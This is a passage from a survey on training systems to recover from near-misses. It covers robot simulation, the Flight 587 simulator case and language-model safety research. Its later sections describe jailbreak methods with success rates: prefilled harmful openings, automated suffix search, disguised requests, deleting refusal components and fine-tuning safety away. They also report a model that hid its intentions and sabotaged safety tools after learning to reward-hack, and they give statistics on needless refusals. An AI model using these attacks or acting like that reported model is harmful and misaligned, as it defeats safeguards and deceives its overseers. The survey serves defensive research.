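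Some of these demonstrations begin after a staged error. The system either pushes the simulated arm off course as it approaches the object, or shifts and tilts the planned grasp so that the gripper misses. It may then move the object as well. The control program makes a new plan from the resulting positions of the arm and object, and the recording contains only this continuation. The system discards continuations that fail.

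Li, Zhang and Liu tested the effect by training a second policy without these disturbances. Both policies picked up the screw in 82.5% of ordinary simulated attempts. In a harder test, the system made the first grasp fail and then moved the screw. The policy with the full training succeeded in 75% of 40 attempts, and the second policy in 40%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the second policy's training also left out random control delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so the recovery examples may not explain all of it.

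The policy without recovery examples still recovered 40% of the time, whereas in the EgoRecovery experiment, policies that had seen only successes never recovered from a failed position. An open gripper above a screw that has moved may look much like the start of an ordinary attempt, especially to a policy that has practised with many layouts. Staged recoveries are presumably most useful where the failed state looks unlike any normal one.

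On a real two-armed robot, the best type of policy succeeded in an average of 74.6% of attempts across seven tasks. This result shows that the simulated demonstrations carried over to reality, but it doesn't show how much the recoveries helped, because all the real-robot policies had trained on the full data. In one demonstration, an operator moved a cone while the robot was reaching for it with one arm, and the robot withdrew that arm and picked up the cone with the other.

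The scene's appearance mattered at least as much as recovery, because a policy can't use a recovery it has learned if it doesn't recognise the scene. A policy trained with a single simulated background succeeded 87.5% of the time with that background and never with any other. Varying the backgrounds during training lowered the 87.5% to 72.5% but raised success with new backgrounds from zero to 70%.

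### Worlds that a network generates

Engineers can train a network, called a world model, to predict what will happen next from the current situation and a proposed action, instead of writing a simulator's rules themselves. By 2026, driving companies including Waymo and Wayve had built world models that generate traffic scenes. These models are attractive for rare hazards because engineers don't have to work out the physics of a ladder falling off a lorry, or wait for it to happen in front of a test car.

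Generated hazards can be used for testing or training, but training is more demanding. In testing, a finished policy drives through the generated scene and engineers record whether it crashes. They don't need to know the ideal response, and if the scene looks wrong, they can discard the result or repeat the test on a track. In training, the policy adapts to the generated scene, so it can learn the scene's flaws, as ALVINN did with the smears. Training also requires a correct action to copy or a reward to pursue.

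Using one world model for both training and testing is risky, because a policy that has learned to exploit an error in the generated world will pass a test that contains the same error. For example, when Bansal and colleagues replayed recorded drives in Waymo's older simulator with their network in control, the other vehicles kept to their recorded movements even if the network drove differently from the recorded driver. A network trained and tested in such a world would never learn that other drivers brake or swerve in response to it.

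World models also tend to be weakest at the events people most want them to simulate. Recordings of competent driving contain few crashes, so a model trained on them has the same gap in its data as the learner it is meant to help. A small robot experiment supports this concern. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two world models on demonstrations of a robot pushing a T-shaped block, each with 200 additional rollouts from a policy. One model's rollouts came from an early version of the policy whose behavior still varied, and the other's from a later, more repetitive version. The model with the varied rollouts predicted new video more accurately, with roughly a fifth less squared error per pixel.

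Both models' predictions got worse further into the future. The squared error nearly doubled between the first four predicted frames and the next four, which each model had to predict from its own output. Errors compound inside the simulator too. A skid and recovery may take several seconds of video, and the recovery comes at the end, where the prediction is least reliable.

### Judging imagined accidents

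A person may be able to recognise a dangerous situation without being able to say how to escape it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that relies on this ability. A world model generates short imaginary runs, and a person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several networks learn to predict these marks, and their predictions are used as a reward for the system being trained.

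The reward for a step is Σ p(c)R(c), where p(c) is the predicted probability of mark c and R(c) is the fixed number of points for that mark. Suppose a good step is worth 1 point, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −10. A step with a 60% chance of being good and a 5% chance of being unsafe then earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 points.

Most randomly generated runs would be dull, so the program searches for the run τ that maximises

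J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here p(τ) measures how plausible the run is according to the world model, and J measures how useful the person's marks would be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J in turn, to find runs on which the networks disagree, runs with a very high predicted reward, runs with a very low one, and runs unlike any the person has marked before. The high-reward runs reveal bad behaviour that the networks wrongly score highly, and the low-reward runs supply examples of danger. The weight λ keeps the runs plausible. If it is zero, the runs may be nonsense, and if it is very large, the program generates only ordinary events.

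After training, the system uses the world model to plan and chooses the actions with the highest predicted reward. It therefore has to work out recoveries for itself, and a plan that succeeds in the world model can still fail in reality.

In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The earlier methods tested learned to recognise none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But the "users" were programs that gave the correct marks, so the results don't show how well people can judge imaginary runs. A person might easily miss a skid in a blurry generated video.

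Reddy and colleagues trained their world model on random actions, which explore many states but would be reckless in a real car. They suggest that safe expert demonstrations could be used instead. That would remove the danger, but the world model would have little basis for predicting an accident.

### What pilots learned from a simulated upset

Airlines were training people with simulated emergencies long before engineers used them to train neural networks, and one accident shows how an unrealistic exercise can do harm. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its vertical tail fin shortly after leaving New York's John F. Kennedy airport. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) examines the pilots' training in detail.

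The plane had flown into wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft. It was already banked 23 degrees to the left, and the turbulence would have rolled it about 10 degrees further. The first officer, who was flying, turned the control wheel hard to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. He then pushed the pedals fully one way and the other for several seconds. The plane swung further sideways each time, until the load on the fin reached about twice the maximum its designers expected in service. According to the NTSB, the plane would have steadied itself if he had stopped at any time before the fin broke.

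American Airlines had taught its pilots to recover from upsets, such as extreme bank angles, in a course called the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program. Its classroom teaching encouraged them to use the rudder to help roll the plane level. In one simulator exercise, the instructor told the pilot they were taking off behind a large jet. The simulated plane rolled about 10 degrees one way and then past 90 degrees the other.

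The exercise was meant to give pilots practice at recovering from an extreme bank. To make sure they reached one, the simulator disabled their controls until the bank passed 50 degrees or 10 seconds had gone by. Pilots didn't know this, so they could push the rudder pedal all the way, feel no effect, and conclude that turbulence could overpower the plane and that large inputs were harmless.

In 2002, investigators had six pilots repeat the exercise with four prescribed responses, from a partial turn of the wheel with no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees for each response, so pilots had almost no reason to prefer a gentle one. The simulator also couldn't reproduce the sideways forces of a hard rudder input, and its pedals moved further than those in the real plane. At 240 knots, the real pedals should have stopped at 7.9 degrees,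 but the simulator's reached between 10.3 and 18.9.

The scenario was unrealistic in other ways. In pilots' reports of wake turbulence involving large airliners, the bank was usually 30 degrees or less and never more than 60. The NTSB concluded that the exercise could have led the first officer to expect a violent upset and to respond aggressively. The real plane, unlike the simulator, reacted at once to his controls, and he may have mistaken the resulting motion for more turbulence.

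The investigators gave the probable cause as the failure of the fin under loads created by "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs", and listed the rudder system's design and elements of the training course as contributing factors. The rudder was unusually sensitive at high speed, and the first officer tended to overreact to turbulence. The course also contained better advice, including instructions in a video to use the rudder smoothly and in small amounts.

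Two of the five board members wanted the training listed before the rudder design. They pointed out that investigators had found no unusual rudder use by the first officer before he took the course. When a captain on an earlier flight questioned his rudder use, he said the course had taught him to do it. This is strong evidence that the training influenced him, but it can't show whether he would have reacted differently without it.

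The parallel with machine learning is closest for a system that learns from rewards. If every response in a simulator leads to the same result, restraint earns no extra reward, and the system may learn an extreme response that does damage in the real world. Copying an expert avoids this only if the expert's responses are right for the real world, and an expert who has adapted to a faulty simulator may demonstrate the wrong ones.

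The NTSB still wanted airlines to train pilots for upsets. It asked for standards that would prevent "negative training", which leaves people less effective than no training would. It also suggested that simpler equipment, such as a simulator without motion or a computer display, might teach the main points with less risk of teaching something false. American Airlines changed its exercise so that the instructor freezes the simulator in the upset and discusses it before the pilot recovers. The airline also stopped presenting the upset as the result of taking off behind a large jet.

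### Paying for the simulator and the right answer

Pomerleau had tried full simulation before he edited camera images. He trained an early version of ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took about six hours of computing to generate. The network could then follow a single-lane path, but he judged that multi-lane roads and open country would need prohibitively complex scene generators.

Construction time is no longer much of an obstacle for objects on a table. Li, Zhang and Liu's system reconstructed the objects for a task in about five to eight minutes, not counting assembling the scene in the simulator. Reconstructing everything on the table took 22 to 31 minutes. Stacking small blocks and inserting screws were still difficult, perhaps partly because small errors in simulated contact matter more when parts must fit closely.

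Simulators are harder to make accurate for dangerous conditions, because someone has to measure what really happens in them. In 1997, four years before the crash of Flight 587, Airbus's chief test pilot warned that training simulators were unreliable at the edges of normal flight, especially when a plane was moving partly sideways. The same problem affects any simulator built from measurements or recordings. Data on near-misses are scarce, and collecting more can mean creating the hazards that the simulator was supposed to replace.

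The correct response can be as hard to obtain as the hazard. ALVINN's formula is very easy to apply, but the arc it produces doesn't account for other vehicles. ChauffeurNet's smooth curves could pass through a parked car, so they needed penalties. ARSTAG's control program can plan around objects and check whether it has succeeded, but success in simulation doesn't guarantee that a movement will work with real friction or that it was the safest available.

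Discarding failed recoveries also removes the cases that the program can't solve. In one task, the program couldn't find a way to grasp a nut lying flat on the table. The language model made the simulated nut 50% larger and stood it upright, and the program then succeeded. The tests on the real robot also began with the nut upright, so they didn't show what the policy would do with a flat one. If a demonstrator can recover only from mild failures, the data will leave out more severe ones, even if the simulator can produce them.

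The response in an artificial example also has to match the situation. Sun and colleagues compared two ways of adding artificial examples to robot demonstrations. An existing method changed the recorded actions slightly but left the camera images alone, and on some tasks this lowered the success rate of single attempts. They suggest this happened because the altered actions no longer suited the unaltered images. Their own method generated images and actions together, and it maintained or improved the success rate.

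Such errors matter more because simulated training uses so many examples. In Li, Zhang and Liu's screw-grasping test, a policy trained on 50 simulated demonstrations never succeeded, while one trained on 1,000 succeeded 62.5% of the time. Nobody is likely to watch a thousand recordings for each task, so a mistake in the control program can end up in all of them unnoticed. Checking a sample by eye would catch a gripper that passes through a table, but probably not one that closes slightly too hard.

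## Training language models on conversations that have already gone wrong

A language model can practise recovering from a near-miss without a simulator, because a program can create the bad state by writing text. The bad state is a harmful answer that has already begun, and the recovery is to stop and refuse. Safety training normally shows a model whole refusals, which decline a dangerous request from the first word. Like an hour of centred driving, this gives the model hardly any examples of recovery, because the answers rarely start out harmful and then stop.

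Foster and colleagues' guarantee that first mistakes will be rare assumes that the model writes the whole answer itself. But some services let users write the first words of an answer, and anyone who runs an openly released model on their own computer can do the same. Attackers can also word a request so that the model is likely to begin by agreeing. In all these cases the attacker deliberately causes the first mistake, so its rarity in normal use offers little protection.

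### A refusal a few words deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) measured how far into an answer safety training reaches. The researchers used 330 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether each answer complied. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma, the same opening reduced the rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%.

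The base models could already finish a refusal that had been started for them, so safety training could achieve nearly all of its visible effect by changing the opening words. Qi and colleagues found that it mostly does this. They compared the safety-trained model's probabilities for each next token in harmful answers with the base model's, using the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the models agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

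A little arithmetic shows why this is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the first token. If safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks very safe. Once somebody supplies h₁, the probability is 0.9.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary training does not change the second factor. People who write example answers would find it unnatural to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model is almost never penalized for continuing a harmful one.

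### Cutting a harmful answer short

To fix this, they write the missing examples artificially. Each one starts from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. A program keeps only the first k tokens of h and puts r directly after them.

| Part of the example | Content | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Request, x | A request for something dangerous | Context only |
| Truncated beginning, h≤k | The first k tokens of an answer that complies, often stopping mid-sentence | Context only |
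| Refusal, r | "I cannot fulfill your request", followed by an explanation | Copied |

The training minimises

L(θ) = α E[−log pθ(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) E[−log pθ(y | z)],

where z is an ordinary harmless instruction and y is the answer that the original model gave to it. In the first term, only r stands to the left of the bar, so the harmful beginning affects the prediction but the model never learns to produce it. This is masking again. The second term keeps the model's ordinary answers as they were. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 by putting 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones in each batch.

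Half the time, k was 0 and the example was a normal refusal. Otherwise, the program picked k at random between 1 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the refusal began after k tokens. The length varied because a model that always saw the refusal begin after 20 tokens could learn to refuse at that point instead of reacting to the content. The normal refusals matter because the model still has to refuse at the start when it can.

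The safety set had only 256 requests, mostly from an earlier collection of attacks on language models. Qi and colleagues generated the refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat and the harmful answers with a copy of it that they had deliberately made unsafe. The results below show how often the model gave a harmful answer when they supplied the first 5 to 160 tokens of one. Usefulness is the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge preferred the model's answer to an older model's.

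| Longest harmful beginning in training | 5 tokens supplied | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% | 50.7% |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% | 50.1% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 49.5% |

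Training a model to recover from harmful openings of up to 5 tokens did little once it was 40 tokens into a harmful answer. Training with openings of up to 100 tokens still worked at 160 tokens. As with robots, models can recover from failures that go somewhat further than those staged in training, but not indefinitely further.

The training also helped against attacks that it did not imitate. One such attack automatically searches for text that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a request. Its success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same 330 requests, and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another set. Sometimes the trained model began to comply and then corrected itself, which is the behaviour the examples were meant to teach. Requests disguised as programming tasks remained a serious problem, still succeeding 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%.

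The model lost little ordinary usefulness. Besides the drop of about two points in the table, scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming each changed by less than 1.5 points. One obvious limitation is that Qi and colleagues added their examples to a model that had already finished its safety training, because they had no access to Meta's original data. Recovery examples might work better, or just differently, if they were included from the start.

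### Why the later words learn so little

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of shallow safety in the training process. It starts from the tendency of language models to continue in the direction the text is already going. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, then with log-loss the training signal that raises this token's score is 1 − p. At the start of a refusal, p might be 0.1 and the signal 0.9. Twenty words later, p might be 0.99 and the signal 0.01. The late words of a refusal therefore teach the model almost nothing, because it could already predict them.

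Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for models that become nearly certain after some point in the answer. Real models don't become that certain. In the team's measurements, the probability of the exact next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, partly because a refusal can continue in many equally good ways. At 0.5 the signal is weaker than at the start but far from zero, so the theorem probably explains only part of the effect.

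In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also blame a training signal that weakens over the course of the answer. They add that each token influences every prediction after it, so late tokens affect little besides their own prediction. To find what training left unfinished, they look for tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Most of these are punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful ones. The number of such tokens is at best a rough guide to unfinished training, because it was highest at the start of the answer, where safety training had changed the model most.

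Their remedy needs harmful requests with harmful answers, but nobody has to write a refusal for them. It penalises high scores for the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly by comparison, and it trains the model to match a teacher whose scores are

teacher = 1.2 × safety-trained − 0.2 × base.

The formula moves a token's score further in the direction that safety training moved it. If a token scores 1 in the base model and 3 in the safety-trained model, the teacher's score is 3.4.

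On Llama-2-7B-Chat, supplying a harmful opening succeeded 23.0% of the time before this training and 0.5% afterwards. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples reduced the rate to 0.8% in the same comparison, so the two methods worked about equally well. Newer models were harder to protect. Given a harmful opening, the original Llama-3.1-8B complied 90.1% of the time, Qwen-2.5-7B 85.9% and Qwen-3-8B 96.1%. Bach and colleagues' method reduced these rates to 14.8%, 44.3% and 16.4%, with almost no change on tests of general ability. These results show that shallow safety affects newer models as well as the 2023 one, and that the problem is still far from solved on Qwen-2.5-7B.

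### Throwing the bad passage away

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a special marker that means "discard everything so far". After writing the marker, the model starts a new answer, which is all the user sees. The discarded text stays in the model's context, so the model can take account of what went wrong when it writes the new answer.

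Training has two stages. In the first, a program cuts a harmful answer at random points until a safety classifier flags the part before the cut as unsafe. The model is then trained to continue from there with the marker and a safe answer, but not to produce the unsafe part itself. This stage taught the models the behaviour, but they rarely used it. On 1,033 harmful requests, the Gemma model used the marker 2.4% of the time and the Llama model 0.2%.

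The second stage uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In one kind of pair, both answers have the same bad start, but the better one discards it and continues safely while the worse one carries on. The shared start adds the same amount to both log-probabilities, so it cancels out and the model isn't trained to start badly. In the other kind of pair, the worse answer discards a good start and then says something harmful. After this stage, Gemma used the marker on 60.6% of the harmful requests and Llama on 49.9%.

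Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without the marker, and Gemma's fell to 6.1%, compared with 10.8%. The difference was much larger when a compliant opening was supplied, with rates of 2.6% instead of 85.0% for Llama and 11.6% instead of 50.4% for Gemma. Scores on a general test of helpfulness stayed about the same, and the models almost never discarded anything on ordinary tasks.

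The models discarded too much when responding to harmful requests. Llama used the marker about half the time, though the comparison model gave an unsafe answer to only about one request in 20, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded passages were safe. During these tests, users would have waited an extra second on average for the first word they could see, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Making the marker slightly less likely removed most of the delay and lost output while keeping safety similar.

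Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method that tries to make the marker unlikely at every position in the answer. They allowed up to an hour of computing on a powerful chip for each request. The attack succeeded 21.0% of the time against Llama and 27.5% against Gemma, compared with 73.0% and 82.0% for the models without the marker. An older attack that wraps requests in long invented scenarios succeeded more often, at 37.0% and 60.0%, possibly because those scenarios looked nothing like the training data.

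Starting again is wasteful when the only problem is one bad sentence late in a long answer. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore proposes going back to any point in the answer and replacing only what follows. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the kind of violation and states how far back to go. That paper also reports that a model trained on examples constructed by the method in *Backtracking for Safety* gave much worse everyday answers than a normally trained model, as judged by a stronger model.

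No version of backtracking helps once the text has had an effect, such as sending an email.

### Overriding bad reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and mistakes can grow during that reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model and made four larger models continue from there. The larger models' safety scores fell by an average of 36.4%. Reasoning from the safest model in the family raised their scores, so the models were following whichever reasoning they were given.

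Peng and colleagues placed flawed reasoning in the model's context during reinforcement learning. For harmful requests, the reasoning came from a model with weak safety training and led towards compliance. For harmless requests, it came from an overcautious model and led towards refusal. The model being trained had to continue from this reasoning, and the reward depended only on its final answer. It had to find its own way to recover, and training made the successful attempts more likely.

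For each prompt, the learner produces a group of attempts, and each attempt's weight in training is

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where R is that attempt's reward. If two attempts out of eight recover and earn 1 point while the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The recoveries get a weight of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Only tokens after the supplied reasoning count. If every attempt fails, the program drops the prompt, so the method depends on the learner being able to recover at least occasionally.

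The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The middle column shows ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts, 3,000 of which were mathematics problems.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, with flawed reasoning supplied | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
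| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests that sound harmful | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Correct answers to mathematics problems | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

The result for disguised requests is the most encouraging, because nobody supplied any reasoning in that test. Practicing recovery seems to have improved the model's own reasoning as well.

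In experiments that supplied flawed reasoning only for harmful requests, supplying it for all of them made the model less safe than supplying it for half, because the model no longer learned to start well by itself. Flawed beginnings of 500 words worked better than shorter ones, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness fell. When the supplied reasoning was sound, the model did worse than when it was given none, presumably because it could earn the reward just by continuing.

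Peng and colleagues also tested whether the model stayed safe under stronger attacks. When they replaced its entire reasoning, leaving it no chance to reconsider before answering, 98.1% of its answers were still safe, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Telling the model to start afresh and then supplying the same bad reasoning, up to three times, lowered the figure only to 97.4%. In the paper's August 2026 version, they report that attacks that changed the wording of the request were more effective. When the request was disguised as code, rewritten as part of a harmless scenario or combined with automatically chosen text, 12% to 21% of answers were unsafe, compared with 29% to 48% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

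### Attacks that came later

Any defence looks strong against the failures its designers anticipated, so attacks developed after its publication are a better test. In 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested Qi and colleagues' approach on a different kind of bad state, in which the answer begins as a proper refusal but harmful text appears partway through. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and measured how often each version continued the harmful text.

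| Training | 25 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 25 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful beginnings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text anywhere in a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that recovery from harmful beginnings transfers poorly. That seems a little harsh, since the training removed more than half of the failures in a situation it had never included. They also always trained with 50 harmful tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the length and mixed in normal refusals. Still, a model that complies a third of the time after refusing at length hasn't learned a general rule about stopping.

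The third method in the table chooses its bad states to suit the learner, much as DART fits its noise to the learner's errors. For each request, a program tries 32 places to insert the harmful text and calculates

Φ = H − R

for each. H is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful text, and R is the same quantity for the likeliest of four ways to resume the refusal. If H is −1.2 and R is −3.0, Φ is 1.8, and the model strongly prefers to continue. The model then trains on the place with the highest Φ. This training also cut the success of an automated search for added text from 34.5% to 2.5%.

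A related defence, W-DOOR, did less well in a test from November 2026. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes the method, which trains a model to refuse even after unsafe fragments, makes harmful answers less likely, and gives extra weight to words such as "However" that often begin a change of course. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tested it on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Across ten ways of rewording or disguising harmful requests, the attacks succeeded an average of 41.6% of the time without W-DOOR and 35.4% with it. Against an attack that deletes the parts of the network most involved in refusing, W-DOOR reduced the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, only from 0.71 to 0.62.

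Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's own method switches off those same parts during training, a few at a time, so that the rest of the network has to learn to refuse. The ten disguises then succeeded 13.2% of the time, and the deletion attack scored 0.23. The method included no practice on half-finished harmful answers. W-DOOR combines several ideas and the comparison used one small model, so it can't show how much recovery practice contributes. But it is a reason to doubt that such practice alone will protect a model from people who can edit it.

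Retraining is an even simpler attack for anyone with a copy of the model. After Qi and colleagues trained their improved model on 100 harmful examples, it complied with 55.2% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same training.

### What real conversations add

In all these methods, a program constructs the failure. Red-team transcripts record real failures, in which a person deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. They show how trouble builds over several turns, which arguments people try, and what the model did wrong. They have the same advantage over constructed examples that takeovers have over acted failures, except that the model in the transcript is often older than the learner and may have had different weaknesses.

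*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic built one large collection of conversations. Participants wrote a short plan and then talked to an assistant that offered two replies at each turn. They chose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there. The researchers used these choices to train a second model to score replies for harmlessness, then used its scores to make assistants safer.

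A transcript of a conversation that went wrong shows how the trouble arose but not how to recover from it. Training a model to copy the assistant's last reply would teach the failure, and masking that reply leaves nothing to copy. Pairs of replies do carry some information, much as recorded collisions can train a critic to recognise danger, but the better reply in a pair may still be bad. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that because people always picked the more harmful reply, the models never learned what a sophisticated response might look like after the first turn. The researchers had hoped for something like a "hostage negotiator", who explains the problem and tries to change the person's mind, but a flat refusal was enough to get a very good score.

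To turn a transcript into a recovery example, someone has to find where it went wrong, keep the conversation up to that point as context, and write a good continuation for the model to copy. *SaFeRDialogues* (2021) did this with hostile conversations whose fourth message was unacceptable. One group of workers wrote a reply pointing out the problem, and others wrote a response that took the criticism well and encouraged civility. Of the 11,246 responses, 7,881 (about 70%) passed a separate check.

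These examples teach a different skill from Qi and colleagues' refusals, because the bad message has already reached the other person and the model has to acknowledge it and repair the conversation. Stopping mid-sentence is better when it is still possible, but a model that has only learned to stop has not practised apologising.

Real transcripts also have gaps. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited the harmlessness data behind Anthropic's assistant and found that the workers had received no clear guidelines on what counted as harmful. Most of them took it to mean racist, violent or illegal. The audit sorted their prompts into ten topics, including theft, drugs, privacy and pranks. One topic consisted of irrelevant prompts, such as whether time flows only forwards. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs from this dataset in which a classifier judged the preferred answer safe and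 the other unsafe, they discarded about 90% of the data. Transcripts of people asking for offensive or illegal things would probably not help much with an agent that is halfway through a damaging series of commands.

### Refusing too much

A model that practises abandoning answers may start to abandon good ones. Anthropic had this problem before anyone trained models on truncated answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages, and that the resulting assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after a single objectionable question. It had learned to get out of trouble but not to return to being helpful, which in robotics terms is recovery without correction.

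Some methods increase refusals of harmless questions much more than others. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko counted refusals on 100 harmless questions containing words such as "kill", as in killing a computer program. W-DOOR raised the number from 2 to 9 on the Gemma model. Deep Refusal, another safety-training method, raised it from 5 to 48 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but also more than halved the success of disguised requests. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's own method lowered Llama's count to 1, but its training included 150 other questions from the same test, so that result overstates how well the method works.

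General tests can miss needless refusals because few of their questions sound dangerous. Qi and colleagues found only a small drop in usefulness, which is reassuring for everyday instructions but is little evidence of how a model would answer a nurse asking about overdoses. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that staging both harmful answers and needless refusals is a good precaution. Their 8-billion-parameter model gave fewer helpful answers to harmless questions after ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when it had also practised overriding needless refusals.

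### Who has to read it

Recovery data contain the harmful text that the training is meant to prevent. If a masking error made the harmful half a training target, the model would learn to comply, and such examples can also make a model misbehave on subjects far from those in the examples. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on only 100 harmful answers, six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. Their recovery set contains 256 harmful answers, so anyone who removed the refusals could use it to undo safety training. Qi and colleagues keep the data out of their public code and ask people to sign an agreement before downloading them.

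The work can also be hard on people. A red-teamer who picks the worse of two replies at every turn reads 20 replies in a ten-turn conversation and has to keep thinking of ways to make them worse. Participants in the Anthropic project could at least stop after each task. Writing the recovery exposes more people to the same material. For each conversation in *SaFeRDialogues*, one person provoked the bad message, another objected to it, and a third wrote the recovery, before the conversation went through a further check.

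Constructed examples spare people much of this. An unsafe copy of a model can write the harmful beginnings, a classifier can find where an answer turns bad, and with Peng and colleagues' method the model being trained works out its own recovery. Someone still has to check that the classifier is right, and it can find only the kinds of harm it recognises. Discovering new kinds still largely depends on people willing to look for them.

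## Unintended lessons and accidents

Recordings of near-misses contain mistakes as well as recoveries, so a system trained on them may copy the mistakes. It may also learn to respond to signs of staging instead of danger, or to start recovering when nothing is wrong. A staged danger can also have real consequences.

### Learning the mistake

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiments, in which models that had learned to write insecure code also became more likely to promote anti-human views. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a large Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its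 score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage varies a lot between test questions, so a short list of questions could easily miss it.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic on reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task. The model practised in real coding environments and began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

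Even examples that look harmless can cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues produced some emergent misalignment by training a model to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not produce it. The insecure-code and reward-hacking experiments also included control datasets of very similar examples without the misbehaviour, and training on these did not cause broad misalignment. The subject of the examples therefore seems to matter less than the behaviour the model learns to produce.

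The main reason to expect masked recovery data to be safer is that masking removes the harmful text from the training targets. If a harmful beginning and the recovery from it are each 50 tokens long, half of the training targets in an unmasked example are misbehaviour, even though the example ends well. But the model still processes the harmful text as context, and the same network produces all of its output, so masking makes harmful side effects less likely but can't rule them out.

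Lauffer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from recovery data. Their larger student lost nearly all the benefit of expert takeovers when it also copied its own earlier turns, but they measured how many software problems it solved, not how it behaved on other subjects. Qi and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues, found that practice with masked harmful beginnings made models safer when they received harmful requests, which is reassuring but doesn't test for emergent misalignment. A proper test would train one copy of a model on masked recoveries, one on the same recoveries without the mask and one on ordinary good answers, then ask all three a wide range of unrelated questions.

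### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

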